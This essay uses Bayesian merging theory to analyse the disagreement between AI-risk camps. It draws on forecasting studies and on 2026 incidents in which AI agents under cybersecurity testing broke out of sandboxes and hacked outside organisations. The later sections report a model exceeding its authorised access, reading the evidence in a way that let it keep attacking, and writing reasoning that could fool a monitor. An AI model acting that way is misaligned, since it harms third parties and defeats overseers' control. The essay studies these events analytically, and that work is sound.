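This gives a reason to care about merging that does not depend on any agent's confidence in it. If people may hold opinions that never merge with compatible ones, no test that is fair to real experts can reliably expose false experts. But when opinions must have the Blackwell–Dubins property, the theorem guarantees only that some run of data would expose Bob. In the example, that run is 29 heads, which may never occur, and an ignorant Bob could pass on almost any other data. Pomatto and colleagues also show that Alice cannot in general strengthen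 her test so that it exposes Bob on all but a topologically small set of sequences.

### No deadline

None of these results, including the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, limits how long merging may take, so an agent who wants a limit has to calculate one from the particular priors and evidence.

Vovk calls the lack of any such limit a big disadvantage of his long-term result, inherited from Blackwell and Dubins, and says it is not obvious how to remove it. He does give an explicit bound for forecasts of the next observation. The gambler can ensure that the natural logarithms of the two stakes add up to at least the sum of the squared distances between the forecasts so far. If neither stake has passed £100, that sum is at most about 9.2. The two forecasters have therefore differed by 30 percentage points or more at most 102 times, by 10 points or more at most 921 times, and by one point or more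 at most about 92,000 times.

If the forecasts concern one event a year, 921 disagreements could last for nine centuries. The bound also limits the number of disagreements but not when they occur. Two forecasters could agree about the next observation a thousand times before they first disagreed, and the gambler would win nothing from either of them until then.

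## What forecasting studies show about the two AI risk camps

The agents in the earlier examples started at 20% and 0.12% because those were the median forecasts of two groups of real people at the end of a study. The Forecasting Research Institute brought the groups together in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed about AI. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, describes the study. The institute's longer report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024), gives many of the individual forecasts, from which one can calculate how each person would interpret a piece of evidence.

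### Eight weeks of argument

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The sceptical camp had nine superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and two domain experts. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, all eleven had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned camp had eleven AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The institute expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

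The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them does not show how divided other people are. The definition of catastrophe was also strict, requiring either human extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other camp, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might divide them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, each camp could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other camp did. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, though they allow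 that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it.

| | Concerned camp | Sceptical camp |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the start | 4% to 65% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Raised their forecast | 0 | 6 |
| Lowered their forecast | 6 | 4 |

The ratio between the two medians' odds fell from about 333 to 208, or about two thirds of a doubling out of the 8.4 that separated them at the start. Even this small change overstates how much the participants persuaded each other. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave the public and political response to AI risk as the reason. At the time, GPT-4 had just come out and governments had begun to talk about regulation. One of the six sceptics who raised their forecasts was only correcting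 a typing error.

Another sceptic raised their forecast tenfold after applying the rule that a present probability must equal the average of the possible later ones. This participant had started at one in a hundred million, but guessed that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards, and so concluded that it was too low.

Small shifts in belief are common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports answers from scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had carried out studies together, whereas the participants in the AI project mostly exchanged arguments that many of them already knew.

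### The questions that divided the camps

The participants and the institute suggested about 250 near-term questions that might explain the disagreement. The institute turned the best into 33 questions on which participants spent about ten minutes each, and four on which they spent about an hour. All but one would resolve by the end of 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it happened. The institute then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each participant's answers implied if the event did not happen.

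With eleven people in each camp, there were 121 pairs of opponents. The last column of this table shows how much the median pair's disagreement would be expected to change once they learned the answer:

| Event | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | −5.4% |
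| A robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | −2.8% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software, unasked | 10% | 2% | −1.6% |
| AI meets the study's standard for coding | 65% | 70% | +1.0% |
| AI meets the study's standard for solving new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | +1.6% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | +5.3% |
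| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | +10.3% |

The first question, whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would reach this conclusion by the end of 2030, did best. In one of its two versions, it would reduce disagreement more than any other question for 49 of the 121 pairs. But it was expected to close only about a twentieth of the median pair's gap.

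The last question would push the camps apart because they trust different people. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If several prominent ones became much less worried, the concerned camp's median forecast would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts at all. One of them, called Gus in the report, said these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their opinion would matter only if they had good reasons for it. Each camp's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people who reasoned as they did would change their minds.

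Several popular subjects of debate hardly affected participants' forecasts of AI risk. The median participant in each camp gave the same forecast whether or not the US economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030, and whether or not the government would require tests before companies released AI systems.

The sceptics' initial estimates were so low that no question could have been expected to move them much. By the same rule about averages, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will later exceed 1%. The institute also did not ask how participants would respond if several surprising events happened together. The small effect of each question therefore does not show that the combined effect of the events of the 2020s will be small.

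### From conditional forecasts to likelihood ratios

A forecast of catastrophe on the supposition that some event happens contains a likelihood ratio, because that ratio is what turns the present odds into the new ones:

likelihood ratio of the event = odds of catastrophe given the event / present odds of catastrophe.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the figures for a concerned participant, Yael, and a sceptical one, Blake (both aliases), whose expected change on the METR question was the median for all pairs. Yael put the probability of a catastrophe at 22.9%, rising to 30.5% if testers found the dangerous abilities. The odds go from 0.229/0.771 = 0.297 to 0.305/0.695 = 0.439, so the likelihood ratio is 0.439/0.297 = 1.48. Blake put the probability at 0.20%, rising to 0.22%, which implies a ratio of 1.10. Both would therefore treat the finding as evidence of danger, but not as strong evidence.

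Yael and Blake's disagreement about catastrophe came almost entirely from their priors. Before the finding, Yael's odds were about 148 times Blake's, while their likelihood ratios differed by a factor of only 1.34. If Blake had interpreted the finding exactly as Yael did, Blake's forecast would have risen to only 0.3%. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% probability and Blake gave it 15%, but this difference mattered even less. If Blake had given the finding Yael's probability and kept the same conditional forecasts, Blake's overall forecast would still have been 0.20%.

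The finding would widen the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, while its absence would narrow the gap to about 19, mainly because Yael's forecast would drop to 19.4%. The institute combined the two participants' probabilities for the finding into one of about 22%. It then used its logarithmic measure of disagreement to calculate an expected reduction of 5.35%, or about 1.2 points. Yael's probabilities imply that the gap would stay the same on average, whereas Blake's imply that it would shrink by about 1.8 points, because Blake thinks Yael's forecast will probably have to come down.

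The same calculation for other participants gives a more varied picture:

| Participant | Probability of the finding | Catastrophe, now | Catastrophe, given the finding | Likelihood ratio of the finding | Likelihood ratio of no finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 1.48 | 0.81 |
| Riley (concerned) | 55% | 30% | 35% | 1.26 | 0.73 |
| Ume (concerned) | 6% | 60% | 3% | 0.02 | 1.17 |
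| Blake (sceptical) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Flint (sceptical) | 1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Gus (sceptical) | 3.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 10.5 | 0.67 |
| Kim (sceptical) | 0.1% | 0.02% | 5% | 263 | 0.75 |

Riley and Flint would respond to the finding in nearly the same way, with ratios of 1.26 and 1.18, but they would respond differently to its absence. Riley thinks the finding is more likely than not, so years without one would lower the odds Riley gives to catastrophe by about a quarter. Flint expects no finding, so Flint would learn almost nothing from its absence. The institute calculated that learning whether the finding occurs would remove about 23% of this pair's disagreement in expectation, far more than for Yael and Blake.

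Kim, a different kind of sceptic, gives odds of catastrophe about 1,500 times lower than Yael's, but only about 8 times lower if testers found the dangerous abilities. Kim wrote that an AI system spreading like a virus would be "incredibly scary", but gave only a one in a thousand chance that testers would find that one could do this. With Yael's probability of 31.5% for the finding and the same conditional forecasts, Kim's forecast of catastrophe would have been about 1.6% instead of 0.02%. So more than half of the gap between their odds, measured in doublings, comes from how probable they think the finding is.

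Ume, the most worried person in the table, would take the same finding as very good news. Ume reasoned that nobody should let a dangerous system demonstrate such abilities in an open environment. If testers did so and published the result, the system probably shared its makers' goals and was cooperating. After the finding, Ume would be at 3% and both Kim and Gus at 5%, so two sceptics would be more worried than a member of the concerned camp.

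Ume's camp was just as divided about economic growth. Vincent's forecasts imply a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 for a year of 15% growth, because AI that could transform the economy would probably also be powerful enough to destroy it. Stella's forecasts imply a ratio of about 1/11. Stella pointed out that the question counted output from AI only if humans controlled the AI, so such growth would mean that people had learned to control very capable systems. Across both camps, ten participants thought rapid growth would indicate more danger, eight thought it would indicate less, and four thought it made no difference.

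Most of the sceptics, then, differ from the concerned camp mainly in their priors. Only two of the eleven, Gus and Kim, would make what the institute called a major update on the METR question, and for Kim the probability of the finding accounts for much of the gap. Likelihood ratios vary at least as much within the concerned camp as between the two camps. But a "prior" here is just a person's opinion in 2023, which was already a posterior formed from years of evidence and argument. The participants may have reached such different opinions partly because they interpreted that earlier evidence differently.

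### How far to trust the ratios

A likelihood ratio calculated from a conditional forecast is only as reliable as the forecast. One question asked whether AI would kill people in two separate incidents, the second much worse than the first. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median forecast of catastrophe if both incidents happened was 37%, higher than their unconditional forecast. When they spent an hour on a similar version, the median was 17%, which was lower than their unconditional forecast and so made the incidents evidence against catastrophe.

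Participants also misjudged how they would respond to real events. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but several of them lowered their forecasts during the study because of political attention to AI. They may have learned something from that attention that they would not have learned from the particular policies in the questions, but the mismatch is still a reason to doubt the other conditional forecasts.

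People can also appear to disagree about likelihoods because they are imagining different events. If a question supposes that an AI system resists being shut down, a concerned person may picture a system that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory system that barely meets the definition. They would give different conditional forecasts even if they would respond identically to either event once they saw it. More precise questions would help, though Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that they could eliminate the problem.

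The small sample makes the rankings of most questions uncertain too. When the institute repeatedly drew new groups of eleven from its own participants, only a few questions stayed near the top. This resampling shows how much chance affects the results for people like these, but it cannot correct for how the institute chose them. A different set of sceptics might have included several people like Kim or none.

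### Which outcomes and which centuries

The camps did not disagree equally about everything bad that AI might do. Their median forecasts were much closer for less extreme outcomes and for longer periods:

| Claim | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
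| AI causes any of six very bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |
| AI causes any of the six in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 88% | 90% | 0.8 |

The six outcomes were three kinds of extinction, the loss of half the population, and two kinds of severe and lasting misery. The camps' probabilities of existential catastrophe this century are 7.7 doublings apart. Asking about this wider group of outcomes instead removes about five of those doublings, and extending the period to the next thousand years removes about two more. Both camps expect very capable AI, but they disagree about how soon it would become more powerful than humanity, whether its goals would give it a reason to kill everyone, how hard that would be, and how well people would respond.

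Part of the disagreement comes from different views about how the world works. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that large changes usually take a long time, and concerned participants from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. A participant called Teshi also observed that sceptics list the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants list the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. Multiplying the probabilities of six independent steps, each with a 50% chance, gives about 1.6%, so the first method makes extinction look very unlikely and the second makes survival look very unlikely.

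Data from the 2022 tournament also suggest a difference in general outlook. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasts of another catastrophe that seemed to have little to do with AI. The third of respondents most worried about AI gave it a 0.14% chance by 2100, and the least worried third gave it 0.01%. The paper argues that the experts are more likely to be too pessimistic than the superforecasters are to be too optimistic. Pessimistic people may be more inclined to study catastrophes, and their work does not necessarily correct their pessimism, whereas superforecasters learn from their mistakes whenever their questions resolve.

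This argument gives some reason to discount experts' alarm, but superforecasters get their feedback mostly on short-term questions. In one large forecasting project that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of accuracy on a question about 2100, and recent results on AI have counted against the superforecasters.

### Whether mistakes about progress changed estimates of risk

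According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the 2022 tournament, which ran from June to October. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved. On these, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall and much more accurate than educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated progress in AI.

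Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal in 2035 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts expected this in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

The equal scores are weak evidence about the two camps, because the tournament did not compare people who were worried about AI with people who were not. The 38 questions also covered subjects such as climate technology, and the experts included specialists in nuclear and biological risks.

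The tournament's results on AI favour people who expected fast progress, but they cannot show whether anyone who was wrong about progress changed their estimate of risk, because participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022. The 2023 study did follow people through a period of rapid progress. After the release of GPT-4, the concerned camp unexpectedly became slightly less worried, largely because other people had started to take the danger seriously.

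A forecaster's conditional forecasts show whether correcting a mistake about AI progress should change their estimate of the risk. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, another of the institute's studies, experts and superforecasters expected AI to gain certain abilities relevant to biological risk no earlier than 2030, but it already had some of them. The experts thought such abilities would raise the risk, so learning of the mistake should have made them more worried. But they also thought safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the risk back close to its earlier level, so how much more worried they should have been would depend on whether anyone adopted those measures.

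In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% whether or not AI met the study's standard for coding. Someone with that view could be surprised by how well AI writes programs and have no reason to worry more. But the sceptics' answers about the longer term suggest that the pace of progress does matter to them. Their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned camp. One sceptic, James, said that a forecast for the 22nd century or later would be substantially different, because AI would have had time to become far more capable, develop harmful goals and act on them. If progress is faster than James expected, some of that danger moves into this century, so a sceptic whose low estimate depends on such delays has reason to raise it. A sceptic who mainly doubts that AI could kill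 everyone, or would have that goal, has much less reason to do so.

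## How the failure conditions apply to evidence about AI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's servers, and Anthropic then found similar incidents in its own tests. People in both camps published what they thought the news showed, so we can ask whether they disagree about priors, about likelihoods, or about whether such events have anything to do with an existential catastrophe.

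### The Hugging Face hack

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes what happened when OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The test gives an AI system a known software weakness and asks it to use that weakness to break into a computer. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and believed the agents had no internet access. The agents broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, apparently to find the test's answers.

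Alexander calls this a textbook case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal in ways its makers did not intend. Some people replied that the agents had only done what OpenAI told them to do. Alexander answers that misalignment was always going to look like that, and that the hack was not conceptually new or surprising.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, had "zero concerns" about the hack and similar incidents. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him blaming "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained the agents. He is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

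Alexander and LeCun disagree about the danger of AI, and the hack seems to have changed neither man's opinion. Alexander already expected such incidents, and LeCun thinks bad sandboxes explain them whether or not AI threatens human survival. Both in effect give the hack a likelihood ratio close to 1, so their disagreement comes from what they believed beforehand.

Other readers do disagree about the likelihoods. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger in the concerned camp, argued in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026) that better safeguards will not be enough as models improve. He says companies would have to fix the training that produces such behaviour, and that nobody knows how. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan see the same events as partly reassuring. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment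 Institute, argued that AI may transform society as electricity did, but that people should not think of it as a separate, superintelligent species. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they point out that the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, and that the public reaction was fierce. They take this as support for their view that AI's dangers will emerge gradually enough for people to respond.

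According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the economist Tyler Cowen also found the mildness of the hack reassuring. Alexander objects that light rain at the edge of a hurricane does not show that the hurricane will be weak. These views can both fit in one calculation. The news had two parts, that a hack happened and that it did little damage, and their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% thinks a hack was 1.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Suppose they also think a first hack had a 90% chance of being mild if a catastrophe is coming and a 99% chance if not, a ratio of 0.91. The mildness is then slightly reassuring, but the news as a whole raises their probability to about 25%.

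If they had been sure that a hack would happen whether or not a catastrophe was coming, the first ratio would be 1, and the same news would lower their probability to 18.5%. So people who call the hack entirely predictable should find its mildness slightly reassuring, unless they think, as the hurricane comparison implies, that a first hack is just as likely to be mild if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't.

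In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport (2026), also a computer scientist, responded to Anthropic employees who had warned that AI could kill billions of people. He wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that simply scaling up today's language models will not produce one. If he is right, break-ins by today's agents give us as little evidence about extinction from superintelligence as tosses of an old coin give us about its replacement.

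Some inferences fail even for people on the same side of the dispute. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected when others said the hack proved that current alignment techniques do not work. He suspected that OpenAI had never applied those techniques to some of the models involved. If so, the hack was equally likely whether or not the techniques work. Alexander points out that Shlegeris was only guessing about what OpenAI had done.

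### How Anthropic changed its reading

On July 30, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos drew a similar conclusion in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He had called the Hugging Face hack mainly a failure of containment, and he thought the same lessons applied to Anthropic's incidents.

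Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident and withdraws the earlier interpretation. In experiments, the company had restarted a model partway through an incident, changed the evidence the model saw and watched what it did next.

The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. They should have stopped it if it had attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and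 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

The older Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

Like the biopsies for the two doctors, these experiments tested explanations that predicted different results. Anthropic could check whether the model had been mistaken or reckless, and it changed its first reading within two months. The experiments could not show how much more probable such recklessness makes a catastrophe. A concerned reader can stress that Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious, and that Mythos 5's reasoning would have fooled one of the company's new monitors. A sceptical reader can point to Anthropic's belief that a properly isolated environment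 would have prevented all four incidents, and to the fact that the models never pursued goals beyond the assigned task.

### Who changed their minds, and about what

Kapoor and Narayanan concluded from the evidence that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity. They now think agents may soon make cyberattacks widespread and that governments and companies should act urgently. But they still hold their broader view of AI as a normal technology.

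Anthropic changed its view of how much harm the known kinds of misalignment could do, though it did not think it had found a new kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face hack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". He also said that OpenAI had paused training and that the world might have to pace the development of AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, became more hopeful that summer after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. According to Alexander, the letter raised Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by several percentage points at most.

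Of these people, only Kokotajlo reported changing his estimate of the chance of survival. The others changed their opinions about companies' competence, the abilities of current models, the harm that misalignment can do, or the need to slow down. How each of these affects a person's probability of catastrophe depends on what they think it will lead to.

### The charge of dogmatism

Alexander found it hard to understand why anyone had updated on the hack. He recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early advocate of concern about AI, tends to respond to such events by saying he has imagined them too often for them to affect him. To a sceptic, this may sound like a dogmatic prior.

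The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people who can predict that more capable AI will frighten them should already be frightened. If they adjust correctly now, seeing that AI will on average leave them no more frightened, because a Bayesian's current probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing new evidence.

But the rule also requires people who expected an event to admit that its absence would have counted against their view. Suppose an agent who put the probability of catastrophe at 20% was 95% sure that AI agents would hack an outside company by the end of 2026. The agent thought a hack was 99% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 94% likely if not. The hack then raises the agent's probability of catastrophe only to 20.8%, so saying "I expected that" is reasonable. If 2026 had ended without a hack, however, the probability should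 have fallen to 4%. Someone who would have stayed at 20% either did not expect the hack in the way they claim or did not think it was related to catastrophe.

Alexander also writes that a true superintelligence would try to prevent any useful warnings. Early incidents and a later absence of incidents could then both seem to support concern. The two claims are consistent because they concern AI systems of different abilities, but a sceptic may still wonder which observations would count against concern. Anyone who makes both claims should say in advance when they expect the incidents to stop, and how they would tell a dangerous absence of incidents from a safe one.

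The same questions apply to the sceptics. LeCun's "zero concerns" does not necessarily mean a probability of zero, just as a forecast rounded to 0% does not. His explanation of the incidents, which he calls "totally preventable", would fail if agents kept escaping from well-designed sandboxes. Newport says that we do not even know whether superintelligent machines are possible, so evidence could still persuade him that they are. He also says that many key innovations would have to come first, so he should become less sceptical if those innovations arrive.

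In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor even rejected evidence that seemed to favour them. Some people had moved towards their view because GPT-5, a new OpenAI model, had disappointed them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* suggested that these people might not have understood the view. This was consistent, because the thesis did not depend on the quality of one model. But it has the same drawback as Yudkowsky's lack of surprise, because if the quality of one model cannot support the thesis, it cannot count against it either.

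The charge of dogmatism therefore fits individuals better than whole camps. In the 2023 study, the concerned participant Ume and the sceptics Gus and Kim all said that one finding about dangerous abilities would change their estimates at least tenfold. The estimate of another sceptic, Blake, would hardly have changed.

### Whether a single probability can describe ignorance

All of this assumes that people can sensibly assign probabilities to an AI catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability does not distinguish randomness from ignorance.

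Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, and Lohn calls this fraction the Belief in a star. At most four in six could have one, since two are known to be blank, and this fraction is the Plausibility. The gap between the two represents ignorance. Someone who had to give a single probability might say one in three, the share of stars among the sides they had seen, but that figure would not show that half the die was unknown.

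On Lohn's approach, people divide their opinion about catastrophe into three parts that add up to 100%: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. The camps in the 2023 study, which started at 25% and 0.1%, could then share the same Belief in catastrophe:

| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
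|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned camp | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
| Sceptical camp | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

If these figures were right, the camps would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn offers the figures as a mathematical possibility, but thinks the camps' actual arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

It still makes sense to ask whether shared evidence brings people together under this approach, but the answer can differ from the Bayesian one. Suppose several independent pieces of evidence arrive, each giving 50% support to catastrophe and leaving the other 50% as ignorance. Dempster's rule, one of the methods Lohn describes for combining evidence, multiplies the parts of two opinions together, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. For an agent with no ignorance, each piece would double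 the odds of catastrophe, as in Bayes' rule. Five pieces would move ordinary probabilities of 25% and 0.1% to 91% and 3%, but they would move the two Beliefs in the table from 0.05% to about 97% and 94%.

The sceptics in the table change their minds so quickly because half of their opinion was ignorance, which does not weigh against new evidence. A Bayesian would object that anyone who goes from 0.1% to over 90% has treated the evidence as favouring catastrophe by thousands to one, rather than by 32 to 1. The disagreement about priors has therefore partly become a disagreement about how strongly people should respond to evidence when they know little.

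The three ways of failing to converge also remain. An agent who is 100% certain of no catastrophe stays there under Dempster's rule, people can still disagree about what a piece of evidence supports, and some evidence supports neither side. Lohn also acknowledges that different rules for combining opinions give different answers. For two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and have no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined Plausibility of about 4%, while Yager's rule gives 32%. Lohn adds that forecasters have much less practice with these quantities than with probabilities, and suggests continuing to ask experts for probabilities while also asking how strong the evidence is on each side.

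### Making readings easier to check

People could write down their likelihoods before a test takes place, which would expose anyone whose probability of catastrophe would rise whatever the result.

This would not make the likelihoods correct. In the 2023 study, the concerned camp reversed its interpretation of one piece of evidence after more time to think. People also cannot write down likelihoods for events that nobody has imagined. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Likelihoods for broader categories, such as "a model breaks into a real company's system during a test", would have covered the incidents but would not have distinguished a mistaken model from a reckless one.

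Another remedy is to choose questions that will resolve soon and on which the two sides expect different answers. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face hack, and LeCun calls such incidents preventable. Mowshowitz thinks safeguards will not be enough as capabilities grow. The two sides could agree on a list of control methods, find companies that adopt them, and count how often those companies' agents still gain unauthorised access to outside systems over the next two years.

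A low count would support LeCun's explanation of the incidents, and a high count would support Mowshowitz's. But Kapoor and Narayanan expect known methods to become inadequate unless companies keep investing in better ones, so they could accept a high count in later years without changing their view. A concerned person could attribute a low count to agents that had learned to hide their break-ins. The participants would therefore need to agree beforehand on how to search for hidden break-ins.

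People can also check earlier interpretations against what happened. Some sceptics used to argue that language models only imitate people and so have no goals of their own. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says it argued in reply that training models to complete long tasks would give them goals based on success. The Hugging Face hack fits this argument much better than the sceptics' one. In *AI #181* (August 2026), Mowshowitz judged that the scenario's predictions for 2026 had mostly come true.

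That record is a good reason to take the scenario's authors seriously about how AI systems develop. It is a weaker reason to accept their view of how the scenario ends, because a correct forecast of agents' behaviour in 2026 does not test whether misbehaviour would lead to catastrophe. Mowshowitz also shares much of the authors' concern, so a score from judges that both camps had accepted beforehand would persuade sceptics more.

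### Agreeing on what to do

People with different opinions can often support the same action. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe. An agent who cares only about expected losses should accept it if its cost, as a share of the loss it would prevent, is lower than the agent's probability of catastrophe. If the precaution costs 0.1% of the loss, an agent who puts the probability at 20% and one who puts it at 0.12% should both accept it. If it costs 1%, only the first should.

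The sceptical agent accepts a precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss only if it is likely enough to work. If it had only a 50% chance of working, it would be worth no more than 0.06% of the loss to this agent, who would refuse it. The concerned agent would still accept it at a cost of up to 10% of the loss.

Real precautions can also have benefits that do not depend on how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is. Better sandboxes would protect companies like Hugging Face from ordinary hacking, so LeCun and McKerchar have as good a reason to want them as Alexander does. Kapoor and Narayanan support holding companies legally liable for what their AI agents do and doing more research into controlling those agents, and say they share common ground with the AI safety community on many such policies.

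When a precaution is too expensive for the sceptical agent to accept now, the two agents may still agree to take it if a stated danger appears. In the earlier example, the concerned and sceptical agents gave probabilities of 40% and 10% to an intermediate claim about how AI systems behave in use, and their probabilities of catastrophe would rise to 45% and 1% if it proved true. Suppose a fully effective precaution costs 0.5% of the loss from a catastrophe. With all figures as percentages of that loss, the agents' choices look like this:

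| | Concerned agent: expected cost | Concerned agent: expected loss prevented | Sceptical agent: expected cost | Sceptical agent: expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.5% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.12% |
| Act only if the claim proves true | 0.2% | 18% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The sceptical agent refuses to act now but accepts the conditional commitment, because it will probably never have to take the precaution, and if the claim does prove true, the precaution will be worth taking. The concerned agent would rather act now but still gets most of the protection. Both can sign the same agreement even though their probabilities of catastrophe still differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

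Such a commitment works only if the sceptical agent would take the trigger seriously. Kim, whose forecast would have risen to 5% if testers found the dangerous abilities, could accept one, but Blake, whose forecast would have reached only 0.22%, could not. There must also be time to act once the trigger appears, so Alexander's worry that a superintelligence might avoid giving warnings is serious. If he is right, the most dangerous systems would be the least likely to set off the trigger.

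### Deciding what counts as the danger

People again disagree about likelihoods when they have to decide whether the stated danger has appeared. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face hack, AI safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had earlier promised to halt development at that level until it had adequate safeguards. In August, as Mowshowitz noted, OpenAI itself classified a model called Astra as critical in cybersecurity, but the model stayed on track for a wide release. So even when a company agrees that its AI has reached a dangerous level, people can still disagree about what the company must do.

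The wording of a commitment can hide similar disagreements. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI loss of control* that people who write at length about losing control of AI often do not first establish what control is. Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in the Hugging Face hack, and one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. A promise to stop after a "loss of control" would have taken effect in July 2026 under a broad definition, but not under Hammond's stricter idea of a rogue AI.

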